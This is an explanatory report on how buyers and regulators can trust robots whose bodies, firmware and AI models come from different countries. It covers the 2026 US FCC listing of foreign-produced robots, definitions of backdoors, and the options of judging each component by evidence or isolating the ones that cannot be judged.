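# Assurance for robots whose hardware and AI models come from different countries

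## What a mixed-origin robot is made of, and who can change it after sale

A mixed-origin robot is one whose hardware, firmware and AI model come from suppliers under different governments. Firmware is the low-level software, stored in a device, that runs its chips, motors, sensors and radios. In a typical case, a Chinese factory builds the body, an American company designs the computer, and the AI model was adapted from weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) published online by a laboratory in a third country. Several of these suppliers can still alter their part once the robot is in use. Buyers and regulators disagree about how to trust such a machine. Some want to exclude parts by country of origin, some want to judge each part by evidence, and others would use doubtful parts but restrict what those parts can access.

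In June, the American chip company NVIDIA (2026) announced a mixed-origin robot as a standard design for university laboratories. The body is an H2 Plus humanoid from Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, China. Sharpa supplies the hands, and NVIDIA supplies the onboard computer, the software and the openly available AI models. The robot is nearly six feet tall and weighs 150 pounds. Unitree plans to sell it from late 2026, a few months after US regulators stopped authorizing new foreign-made robots.

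### Why origins mix

Chinese firms build most humanoid bodies. Barclays put China's share of 2025 humanoid deployments at around 85%, according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The research group Omdia counted about 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Unitree and its Chinese rival AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

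Other counts of China's share differ a good deal. TrendForce expects China to account for nearly 70% of production in 2026, while The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* reports 97% of shipments. The market researcher IDC gave 82% in August, in *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026), and roughly 95% by October, according to *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026). The figures probably differ partly because some count robots built and others count robots shipped or put to work. Even the lowest leaves less than a third for all other countries. The market is also growing fast. IDC estimates that 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, compared with 18,500 in all of 2025.

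Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025, about six times its humanoid sales, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). TrendForce puts the company's share of the world market at 69.75%.

IDC reports that the American companies Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics still depend on China for motors, actuators (the units that move a joint), batteries and rare earth materials. Chinese companies make up 63% of the key firms in the supply chain for humanoid parts, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

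Chinese robots also depend on foreign parts. MERICS lists five Chinese makers, including Unitree and AgiBot, as early recipients of NVIDIA's Jetson Thor robot computer. Imports make up about 20% of Unitree's procurement, according to Kharon, a firm that researches companies' supply chains and ownership. Unitree doesn't name the foreign brands in its filings, so Kharon inferred them from the catalogs of Unitree's distributors: NVIDIA computers, Intel RealSense cameras, and American and European chips of the kind used to switch power to motors. This evidence is indirect, but NVIDIA has confirmed that Unitree uses its computers.

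Some of the hardest parts to replace are purely mechanical. One German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS. *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* (Cheung, 2025) reports that Swiss, German and American firms hold more than 70% of the market for coreless motors, a small and precise type. A government can cut off the supply of these parts, but nobody can reprogram a ball screw from another country, because it holds no code. A parts list sorted by country is therefore of little use for judging control unless it also shows which parts run code and who can rewrite that code.

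### The layers of one robot

Suppose a water utility in Ohio or Denmark buys a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to walk around a pumping station at night, read gauges and close valves. A Chinese company built the body and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The main computer is an American design with chips made in Taiwan. A local software firm supplied the AI, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that it adapted from openly published weights. The model turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

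This pump-station robot is hypothetical, but dividing the work among several companies is common. *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) describes robot dogs as hardware platforms on which other companies build. Model vendors such as FieldAI and Skild AI sell the autonomy software, integrators attach sensors and connect the robot to the customer's site, and other firms manage the fleet.

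| Layer | Supplier in the pump-station robot | Does it hold code? | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and motor controllers | Chinese robot maker | Controllers yes, motors no | Robot maker |
| Sensors | Chinese robot maker (lidar), various camera makers | Usually | Sensor maker, often by way of the robot maker |
| Main computer | US designer, Taiwanese chip factory | Yes | Owner, software firm, US designer |
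| Firmware | Robot maker and chip suppliers | It is code | Whoever can issue an update the device accepts |
| Radio | Chip supplier, through the robot maker | Yes | Robot maker, using the chip supplier's code |
| Cloud and update service | Robot maker | Yes, on the maker's servers | Robot maker, at any time |
| Model weights | Laboratory that published them, local software firm | Numbers that other code reads | Software firm and owner |

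**Motors and motor controllers.** Each joint has a motor, a gearbox and an encoder that measures the joint's angle. Unitree makes all of these itself, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. A motor controller is a small circuit that adjusts the current until the joint reaches the angle or force set by the computer. Its firmware is the last code to process a command before the joint moves, and it often enforces the limits on speed and force. iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* shows that each motor has its own plug on a single large board, so an owner could in principle swap a motor. But iFixit found no way to order spare parts directly.

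**Sensors.** Besides lidar and cameras, a legged robot needs a motion sensor for balance, and often torque sensors that measure the load on a joint. Many sensors contain a small processor that turns a raw signal into distances or pixels, and the rest of the robot generally uses the result without checking it.

**Main computer.** A robot often has more than one main computer. Unitree's G1 humanoid can carry two. A closed one with a Chinese processor runs the walking software, the radios and the maker's own services, and the other is an NVIDIA computer that developers can program. The pump-station robot has the same arrangement. Its owner can wipe the American computer and reinstall everything on it, but the computer that moves the legs stays as the Chinese maker left it, and the American one only sends it requests. This split may partly explain a disagreement about the G1. SemiAnalysis' *America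 Is Missing The New Labor Economy* described it in March 2025 as entirely free of American components, which is hard to reconcile with Kharon's findings. It may have counted the NVIDIA computer as an optional extra, but that would not explain the Intel cameras.

Unlike the other suppliers, the Taiwanese factory could tamper with the robot only before the chip ships, by making a malicious change to the chip's circuitry (a hardware trojan).

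Every part with a processor runs **firmware**. A well-designed device accepts a firmware update only if it's digitally signed with a secret key, so whoever holds the key decides what the device runs. Owners usually receive firmware without its source code, so they can install or refuse it but can't easily read it.

**Radio.** The NVIDIA reference robot has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and some robots add a cellular modem. Radio chips run their own firmware and handle incoming messages before any other part of the robot does. A cellular modem also gives the robot a connection that the utility's network staff never see.

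**Cloud and update service.** The maker's servers may relay video to a phone app, store diagnostic data and send out updates. The maker can change the software on those servers without touching the robot, so inspecting the robot doesn't cover them. The buyer's government can also restrict updates. US rules permit some software and firmware updates to already authorized foreign robots until at least January 1, 2029, Ganglani reports, and in October 2026 Intel needed a one-year waiver to keep updating and maintaining some of its robots. Blocking updates to keep out harmful changes also blocks fixes.

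**Model weights.** A VLA model uses a language model to interpret what the cameras see, and then produces movements. MERICS credits Google DeepMind with originating the approach in RT-2, and lists NVIDIA's GR00T and Stanford's OpenVLA among the leading models. Chinese companies such as Galbot have narrower models for grasping or navigation. The weights are a large file of numbers and contain no written instructions that a reviewer could check. Once the utility's software firm has downloaded a copy, the laboratory that published the weights can no longer change that copy, but anything that training put into it remains. The software firm replaces the weights each time it retrains the model, so it may well have more regular access to the robot's behavior than the Chinese maker does.

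### Backdoors, vulnerabilities and assurance

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that gives someone access or control the owner did not agree to. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. NIST, the US standards agency, leaves intent out of its glossary entry *backdoor*, which defines the word as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. By that definition, a test account that an engineer forgot to remove is a backdoor. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposed a stricter test with three conditions: intent, consent and access. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress set up, used the phrase "an intentionally designed vulnerability", as the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* records.

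The definition of a backdoor includes intent, which engineers can rarely prove from code. Suppose an engineer finds that the pump-station robot's lidar mishandles a malformed message in a way that lets the sender take control. This flaw is a vulnerability even if the programmer made a mistake, and the same code is also a backdoor if the programmer wrote it for that purpose.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon explain when code alone can show that a backdoor was deliberate. They break a backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and the privileged state that the payload leads to. If the program contains an explicit path from trigger to payload, such as a secret password that skips the normal login, they call it an intentional backdoor, because nobody writes such a path by accident. If the path runs through what looks like a bug, they call it a deniable backdoor when there are outside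 reasons to suspect a purpose, and an accidental vulnerability when there are none. They conclude that nobody can tell these two apart on technical grounds alone.

Thomas and Francillon also took apart eleven real backdoors and found an explicit path in every one, so none was deniable. That is arguably little comfort, because a backdoor that passes for a bug is recorded as a bug and never reaches a list of known backdoors. An investigator can look for other clues, for instance by comparing versions of the software to see when the flaw appeared and whether the change had a legitimate reason. Thomas and Francillon grant that such methods rest on human intuition and give no concrete proof of intent.

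An intruder can do the utility the same damage through an accidental flaw as through a deliberate backdoor. Intent matters more when the flaw has to be fixed, because the maker controls the updates and can use them to correct a mistake, but may not want to remove a flaw it planted.

The utility needs assurance, meaning evidence-based grounds for believing that a system does what it should and has no hidden functions. It can gather evidence that the robot does what it should by running it and watching. Ruling out hidden functions is much harder, since one may stay inactive through every test. Attestation, in which a component supplies signed evidence of its identity and the code it is running, helps answer the narrower question of whether the code is the version that someone approved.

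### Why the supplier's government matters

A government can order a robot maker to help it, even if the maker has no bad intentions. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with a valid legal order, obtain data that a communications or cloud provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. An Australian law of the same year lets officials require a technology company to build a new means of access, although they can't require a "systemic weakness". None of these laws is about robots, and their existence is not evidence that any government has used them on a robot maker.

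Companies can also face pressure without a formal order. MERICS expects that China's national strategy of joining civilian and military technology may make it harder for Chinese robotics companies to avoid ties to defense or the police.

How much a government gains by compelling a supplier depends on how much access the supplier still has to its products. If the supplier has no connection to a robot after sale, the government can use it only before the robot ships. If the supplier runs an update service, the government can order it to send altered software to a single customer years later, after the robot has mapped the building. A clean inspection at delivery therefore can't rule out later tampering.

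Governments can also order a supplier to stop supplying. Unitree's prospectus warns that export controls could disrupt the company's supply of imported parts, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*. MERICS notes that US controls have not focused on robot computers such as the Jetson, but may do so as the chips grow more powerful.

An order from the Chinese government could affect the pump-station robot's legs through the update service, and an order from the US government could cut off replacement computers and perhaps their security patches. The government with authority over the laboratory that published the weights has the least control over the robot, because the utility already has a copy of them.

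## The case for excluding robots by where they are made

The argument for excluding foreign robots rests on what the supplier could do after the sale and how little the buyer could do to stop it. It doesn't require proof that any particular robot has a backdoor.

Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, firmly defends exclusion. In *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, Alden points out that connected robots constantly sense their surroundings, accept commands or updates over a network, and can move around and sometimes handle objects. A hacked security camera can spy on a pumping station, but a hacked robot might also be able to close a valve there.

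A robot's ordinary work is also good cover for spying. The pump-station robot has to film and map the building to find its way around, so the utility can't treat collecting that data as a sign of spying and would have to find out where the data goes. A rule requiring the data to stay in the country would help a little, but Alden argues that it would deal only with leaks, and only if the robot had no hidden channel back to its maker.

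Laboratory testing has limited value because the maker can replace the firmware afterward. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work, so supporters of exclusion give little weight to a Chinese manufacturer's promises, even sincere ones.

Dependence on a supplier is a risk even if no part contains a backdoor, because the supplier can still stop shipping spare parts. Alden lists withheld updates and remote deactivation among the dangers, alongside stolen data and robots turned against people or infrastructure. Dependence may be the hardest part of the argument to answer with evidence about components, because inspecting a motor controller cannot show whether its maker will still sell replacements during a crisis.

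Alden also argues for acting early, before foreign robots are as widespread in homes and factories as foreign equipment became in telephone networks. This is plausible for humanoids, since few are in use yet and a ban now would affect few owners. It's less plausible for robot vacuums, which are already common in homes.

The argument is strongest for parts that a supplier can still change after sale, and for suppliers that answer to a hostile government. Beijing can put far more pressure on a company in Hangzhou than on one in Stockholm. Alden goes further and compares continued imports of highly autonomous foreign-controlled robots to deploying foreign soldiers in American homes and factories. That comparison assumes the supplier keeps control of the robot after the sale, but the degree of control varies greatly between robots. Excluding foreign robots also doesn't address accidental flaws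 in domestic ones.

### The US listing of July 28, 2026

The United States has gone furthest in turning this argument into law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them in the country, and it keeps a Covered List of equipment it can't authorize. On July 28 it added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list (FCC, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, 2026). The list began with named companies such as Huawei. It later expanded to entire categories of foreign technology, starting with drones in December 2025 (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026).

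A group of agencies convened by the White House, not the FCC, made the security judgment. They sent the FCC their determination on July 27, and a 2019 law then required it to update its Covered List. The agencies found that foreign-produced robots create a supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt the economy and national security, and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. They wrote that hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans or help foreign intelligence services, or could "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a US law firm's analysis for its clients, reports that the agencies also cited security failures in robots already in use.

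An advanced robotic device, as the agencies define it, is a machine that moves on the ground and works at a distance from its operator, following commands or its own sensor data. Together with any docking station it weighs more than 4.4 pounds. It also has three things inside:

- a sensor that can perceive its environment
- a wired or wireless network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, which practically any Wi-Fi chip exceeds
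- software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation

According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the definition applies whether the software runs on the robot or on a remote server, and it expressly includes firmware and model weights. A maker therefore can't avoid the definition by moving the AI model to the cloud.

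This definition covers more than humanoids and robot dogs. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has confirmed it includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) reports that in August the FCC added that the definition may include the automated guided vehicles that carry goods around factories and warehouses, even if they follow fixed paths.

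The exclusions are connected cars, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, many medical devices and fixed industrial robots. Other US rules deal with foreign cars and drones. Leaving out fixed industrial robots is harder to reconcile with the security argument. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can't move around and film, but it may well run foreign firmware and accept foreign updates, and its maker could stop a production line by disabling it.

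### How the government decides what is foreign

"Foreign-produced" means anything that isn't a "domestic end product" under 48 CFR 25.101(a), a regulation written to steer government purchases toward American goods. To qualify as domestic, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and components made there must account for more than 65% of its total component cost. Morgan Lewis notes that components of unknown origin generally count as foreign, so a manufacturer that can't trace its parts is at a disadvantage.

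The 65% threshold applies to products delivered through 2028. K&L Gates puts the threshold from 2029 at 70%, citing the FCC's FAQ. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) cites the exact clause of the regulation and gives 75%, as does Crowell & Moring. The determination adopts the regulation's definition, so 75% is the number to plan for.

Parts from allied countries don't count as domestic. Sidley notes that the Defense Department's purchasing rules give credit for components from certain partner countries, but the robot listing uses the stricter civilian rule. The German and Japanese ball screws that dominate the world market therefore count against a robot as much as Chinese ones.

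A bigger uncertainty concerns ordinary commercial products. When the government buys commercially available off-the-shelf goods, it generally waives the component-cost condition and requires only that the goods be made in the United States. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* both describe this waiver as part of the test for robots. If they're right, a company could assemble a robot in Ohio entirely from Chinese parts and sell it as domestic. Alden disagrees, arguing that the waiver applies only to government "acquisitions", while the Covered List governs import, marketing and sale. Alden wants the FCC to settle the question.

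Alden's reading fits the purpose of the listing better, since the law firms' reading would let a maker avoid the rule by moving only final assembly. Even under that reading, a new robot might not qualify as an off-the-shelf item, because procurement rules require such items to already sell in substantial quantities, and a model still waiting for authorization has no US sales.

### The pump-station robot under the test

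The utility's robot meets the definition because it walks, works away from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds, and has cameras, radios and an AI model. The arm on its back doesn't bring it under the exclusion for fixed robots, because the base moves. A Chinese company builds it in China, so it's foreign-produced whatever its parts cost. The Ohio utility can still buy it if the FCC authorized that model before July 28. If not, the maker needs an exemption to sell it in the United States. The utility in Denmark can buy it either way, since the listing applies only to the US market.

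Now suppose the local software firm builds the robot itself, in Ohio. The costs below are invented, and the results are inferred from the wording of the test.

| Component | Made in | Cost | Counts as domestic? | Runs code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs, with motors and controllers | China | $9,000 | No | Yes |
| Arm | United States | $4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Frame, casing and wiring | United States | $2,500 | Yes | No |
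| Main computer | Taiwan | $2,000 | No | Yes |
| Battery pack | United States | $1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| Lidar | China | $950 | No | Yes |
| Radio module | China | $50 | No | Yes |

Domestic components account for $8,000 of the robot's $20,000 total component cost, or 40%, which is too low to pass the test. The main computer doesn't count as domestic, even though an American company designed it, because the test depends on where a component is made.

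If the firm replaces the legs with American ones at the same price, the domestic share rises to 85%, and the robot passes even the 2029 threshold. It still has a Chinese lidar and a Chinese radio, which both run Chinese firmware and together make up 5% of the cost. The radio handles every incoming message and accounts for 0.25% of the cost.

Conversely, a robot with American computers, sensors, radios and motor controllers would fail if bearings, gears and ball screws from Germany and Japan made up 40% of its component cost, even though nobody can reprogram those parts. Cheaper foreign components also count less against the robot.

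The test may also miss foreign parts inside a component. Procurement rules define a component as something built directly into the finished product. If an American factory assembled a robot's leg from Chinese motors and controller boards, the whole leg would arguably count as domestic.

Neither condition depends on the origin of the AI model, although the definition of a robot includes model weights. Sidley concludes that "coverage turns entirely on hardware provenance". It is a fairly safe inference that a robot built in Ohio from American parts could run weights trained in China, or take its commands from servers there, and still be a domestic product. An American model, likewise, would not make a robot built in China domestic. Openly published weights are usually free, so even if a regulator counted them as a component, they would add nothing to the foreign share of the cost.

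The listing doesn't depend on ownership either. Alden acknowledges that it may cover an American company that manufactures abroad and miss a foreign-owned company that manufactures in the United States. A Chinese robot maker could in principle open a qualifying factory in Ohio while still writing the firmware and running the update servers in Hangzhou.

The share of a robot's cost that comes from abroad is a reasonable measure of dependence, because a country that makes most of the robot at home is better placed if imports stop. That share is a poor measure of control, which depends on who can change the code. The listing therefore fits the dependence part of the exclusion argument much better than the parts about compelled suppliers and hostile updates.

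### Robots already on the market

The listing affects only new models. In a fact sheet, the FCC (2026) confirmed that companies can keep importing and selling any robot model it had already authorized, and that owners can keep using their robots. According to Alden, Unitree's G1, the humanoid that most researchers use, remains on sale for this reason. The listing also doesn't affect purchases by the federal government.

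Robots that were already authorized nearly lost their security updates. An FCC rule change that took effect in December 2025 barred equipment on the Covered List from the simplified procedures for modifying an authorized device, which software updates often go through. Sidley notes that without relief from the rule, a robot authorized before July 28 could not have received even a minor security patch.

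The FCC suspended the bar the same day it listed the robots. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows these robots to receive software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029, if the updates reduce harm to consumers. Examples include fixes for vulnerabilities and changes that keep a robot working with new operating systems. The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes.

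This waiver is sensible, since blocking updates would also block fixes, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for exclusion. It lets the maker keep changing every model already authorized. The FCC is also unlikely to see most of the updates. Minor changes generally require no filing, so the maker itself decides whether an update qualifies.

Researchers have another way to get new foreign robots. A company or university can import up to 4,000 units of a model for testing and development, though the FCC has proposed cutting that to 40. Alden supports the cut. Alden also expects the listing to have little effect on demand for Unitree's next generation, because most American buyers of foreign humanoids are researchers. The allowance may matter for the mixed-origin robot that NVIDIA announced for university laboratories, since its Unitree body is a new model.

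Intel was the first company to win special treatment for robots it already used. It runs automated guided vehicles in its American chip factories and worried that the listing would keep them from receiving equipment updates, according to *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (Hess, 2026). On October 22, the FCC granted a one-year waiver that lets Intel keep using, servicing and modifying specified vehicles (EconoTimes, *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities*, 2026). The law firm Wiley, in *Covered List Roundup*, calls it the first waiver to allow hardware changes to an already authorized robot and expects the FCC to consider others while it works on permanent rules.

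The FCC said it granted Intel a waiver to prevent "potential disruptions in the availability of domestic semiconductor manufacturing services", according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). This reason concerns supply and gives no assurance that the vehicles are safe. The determination was meant to protect sites like chip factories, so Intel's dependence on foreign robots was an argument for excluding them, but the FCC treated it as a reason to allow them.

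### Conditional Approval

A maker of a new foreign robot can ask for a Conditional Approval, a government finding that exempts a device or a class of devices from the Covered List. For robots, only the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) can grant one. Makers must apply by January 1, 2028.

The application is demanding. Morgan Lewis lists what it must contain:

- **Ownership:** everyone who holds at least 5% of the company, the nationality of its directors and executives, and any foreign government influence or funding.
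- **Supply chain:** a detailed bill of materials (a list of the product's parts and their suppliers), the country of origin of every component and of the design, the origin of the onboard software and firmware, and the company responsible for updates.
- **American manufacturing:** a plan with dates for making the product in the United States, including investment, hiring and factory space in square feet. The company must report its progress every quarter.

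The software's origin becomes relevant here. The determination treats model weights as a kind of software, so the question about onboard software probably covers them too, although this is an inference. It may not cover a model that runs on a remote server.

Much of this information would help in judging a robot on evidence, particularly the name of whoever controls its updates. But the requirements Morgan Lewis lists don't include an independent examination of the code. K&L Gates reads the process as based more on manufacturing commitments than on a technical security audit.

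Morrison Foerster says the department will consider whether the product threatens national security, whether it makes the supply chain less resilient, and whether the company is committed to manufacturing in the United States. The firm thinks an applicant that relies heavily on Chinese parts is highly unlikely to succeed, even if it makes large commitments to move production. In other product categories, most successful applicants have been based in the United States or allied countries. Since China supplies so many of the motors, actuators and batteries in humanoids, this could also exclude many American robot makers.

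The department granted its first robot approvals on September 9, to four models from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to the FCC's *Conditional Approval and Exemption of Certain Routers and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). All four are lawn mowers, as Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) explains. The FCC's list of approvals that day also included products from about 20 router makers, but no other robots. The mowers' approvals have no end date, unlike the router approvals, which expire after a year or two. A mower from an allied country is an easy case, so these approvals are weak evidence of how the department would treat a humanoid or a robot dog with Chinese-made legs.

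### Security or protectionism

The Chinese government has accused the US of protectionism and promised to retaliate. The US government presents the listing as a security measure that applies equally to all foreign countries. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said the aim was to "secure America's critical supply chains".

Not all supporters of the listing deny that it has an economic motive. Alden welcomes the "protected commercial market" the listing creates, and argues that no American company could rationally invest in a cheap, open robot platform while competing against subsidized Chinese production. Because the listing covers all foreign production, Alden suspects that the Department of War had industrial policy in mind. Sidley also describes Conditional Approval as industrial policy, because companies must make commitments to a national security agency about investment and jobs.

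Countries have a real security reason to make robots at home. A country that can't build or repair its own robots is exposed if a rival cuts off supplies, and a domestic industry may never develop if it has to compete with cheaper imports. But this argument is about whole industries and does little to help a buyer judge a particular robot. Hiring more workers in Ohio, for example, doesn't change who signs a robot's firmware. The danger of Chinese interference also doesn't explain why a robot made in Germany from German parts should need an exemption. A rule aimed only at suppliers that a hostile government can compel would be more like the US restrictions on connected cars, which apply only where there is a link to China or Russia.

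Protection also harms security if it leaves buyers with fewer or worse robots. Morrison Foerster expects the government to narrow the listing in the coming months, as it did with drones and power inverters.

### Bills in Congress and foreign AI models

Since the FCC listing does not cover government purchases, some members of Congress want a separate ban for federal agencies. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026). As drafted, the bill would bar federal agencies from buying ground robots manufactured or assembled by a "covered foreign entity". Such an entity is a company based in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), one under the influence or control of a covered nation's government, or an affiliate of either. A year after the bill became law, agencies would also have to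 stop operating these robots, including through contractors.

The bill would also affect buyers outside the government. After the same year, nobody could use federal grants or other federal funds to buy or operate such a robot. That could affect many university laboratories that use Unitree robots, and the Ohio utility if it paid for the pump-station robot with federal money.

This approach follows the compelled-supplier argument more closely than the FCC listing does. A Swedish mower would be unaffected, and a Chinese company could not avoid the restriction by opening a factory in Ohio. But the draft covers only whoever makes or assembles the robot, so an American company could apparently still use Chinese motor controllers, a Chinese radio and a Chinese AI model.

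The draft also makes exceptions for the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, State and Justice, which could use a covered robot in the national interest, either for purposes such as research and investigations or after modifying it. A modified robot must no longer be able to exchange data with the foreign company, and the head of the agency must find that it poses no cybersecurity risk to national security. The sponsors evidently accept that cutting a Chinese robot's connection to its maker can make it safe enough. If the Pentagon can do that, it's not obvious why a competent utility could never do the same.

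Congress is also considering the GUARD Act and a robot provision in the annual defense bill. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Restrictions on foreign AI models are much narrower. Sidley describes federal policy on models as otherwise deregulatory, and Congress has concentrated on what the government uses. The defense authorization act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, proposed keeping AI from China and other adversaries out of federal agencies more generally. Neither was written for a local utility or its suppliers. The Ohio software firm could adapt weights published by a lab in Beijing, install them on its American-built robot, and sell the result as a domestic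 product.

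## The case for judging components by evidence, and for confining those that cannot be judged

A buyer can learn little about how secure a robot is from the FCC's test of origin and cost. One alternative is to judge each part by evidence about that part. Another is to accept that nobody can fully judge some parts, and to limit the harm those parts can do.

### Judging each part by evidence

If the utility judged parts by evidence, it would ask the same questions about every part that runs code, whether it came from Hangzhou or Ohio. Does it accept only signed updates, and who holds the key? What does it send over the network, and to whom? Have outside testers found flaws in it, and how quickly did the maker fix them? The Chinese radio, despite its tiny cost, would get some of the closest scrutiny, while the German and Japanese ball screws would get almost none because they run no code.

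Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, already does something like this for robot vacuums. It tests each model's privacy and security, factors any flaws into its ratings and asks the maker to fix them. Justin Stewart, who works on digital privacy and security there, objects in *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers* that Conditional Approval requires nothing similar: "There is not one question about encryption, or authentication." Officials may still look into a robot's security themselves, since the Department of War weighs national security risks when it decides on approval.

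In ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026), Chan, national security counsel to the FCC's chairman, more or less concedes that good evidence isn't enough. His understanding is that the government doesn't want to grant broad exemptions for production abroad, even to companies whose ownership and cybersecurity pose no major risk. A maker could therefore show that every part is sound and still have to promise to manufacture in the United States.

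American products have flaws too. *US router ban risks backfiring on security, says academic* (2026) reports that the internet policy scholar Milton Mueller made this argument about the FCC's earlier ban on foreign routers. Two Chinese hacking groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, got in through unpatched bugs, default passwords and ports left open to the internet. Mueller contends that the country of assembly was irrelevant. Volt Typhoon compromised 30% of the visible older routers from Cisco, an American company, within 37 days.

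The robot listing itself is based partly on a flaw of this kind. Servers run by the Chinese company DJI mistakenly gave one owner of its Romo robot vacuum access to about 7,000 other people's vacuums in 24 countries. Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower* reports that the owner could watch and listen through them. Assembling the vacuums in the United States would not have fixed the flaw, because it was in how DJI's servers checked permissions.

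Few robots have a single origin. Boston Dynamics builds its robots in Massachusetts but belongs to South Korea's Hyundai, according to Slashdot's *Who Wins and Who Loses After US Bans Foreign Robots?*. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* notes that a Chinese company, Picea, now owns the Roomba brand. SAN's *How Roombas got swept up in a ban on importing robots* reports that Matic, a Californian company, assembles its robot vacuums in the United States but buys most of its components abroad and may need an exemption. According to Sidley, an earlier listing counted design and development abroad as foreign production, but the robot listing doesn't.

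The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants the FCC to restrict only countries, companies and technologies that pose identifiable risks. It estimates in *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (Disruptive Competition Project, 2026) that the FCC's recent restrictions based on place of manufacture, which also cover products other than robots, could cost about $4.4 billion over five years. Its proposal would only partly base decisions on evidence, because regulators could still reject a Chinese part for its country of origin, though they would no longer penalize a Japanese part for being foreign.

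Chan defends the listing by arguing that a detailed rule might take years to write and more years to amend, and the market would have changed by then. Naming particular companies leads to what Chan calls "whack-a-mole", because a restricted company can sell its products under another label. Chan gives the example of a drone company that apparently lied about producing in the United States, since the manufacturer it named had never heard of the company. But the example also counts against rules based on origin, because companies can fake the paperwork those rules depend on.

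Gathering the evidence would also take a lot of work. The Ohio-built robot has six components that run code. If each one receives an update every quarter, someone has to review 24 updates a year for a single robot model, mostly without source code. Britain set up an evaluation centre to examine the equipment of one supplier, Huawei. Certification schemes could let many buyers rely on one review, provided they all trusted the certifier.

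A bigger difficulty is that a clean test shows that a maker is careful, but not what a government might later order it to do. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports of new humanoid* (Demaitre, 2026), thinks this is why the US restricted more than a few named Chinese companies. He says the administration believes the risk comes from Beijing's authority over all companies operating in China. Judging components by evidence therefore works much better against careless suppliers than against those acting under government orders.

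### Confining parts that nobody can judge

If the utility can't tell whether the legs' firmware contains a hidden function, it can still arrange the site so that one would do little harm. Engineers routinely take such precautions even with equipment they don't suspect, because any machine can fail or be hacked.

The simplest precaution is to cut the robot's link to the maker's cloud. The utility blocks outside traffic at a firewall, removes any cellular modem and manages the robot from a server in its own building. Video then can't leave over the utility's network, and the maker can't use that route to send commands or unexpected updates. But a function already in the firmware could activate on a certain date, or when a certain object appears on camera.

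A robot cut off from its maker also gets no security fixes from the first day unless staff install them by hand. Stacey Higginbotham, a policy fellow at Consumer Reports, warns that robots already on the market may likewise become less secure if the FCC's waiver for updates runs out.

The utility can also put the robot on a separate network, behind a gateway that lets through only a few kinds of message, such as inspection routes going in and gauge readings coming out. An attacker who takes over the robot then can't use it to reach the computers that run the pumps. This works better for a security camera than for a robot with an arm, because the robot can walk to a valve and turn it. The robot also stores maps and recordings, which leave the building if it goes back to the maker for repair.

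Replacing the software removes more of the maker's influence. The walking software is hard to replace, because someone has to write a new program that keeps the robot balanced, possibly without documentation for the hardware. New software can also introduce accidental flaws. It leaves the original firmware in the motor controllers, lidar and radio, and it can't remove a hardware trojan.

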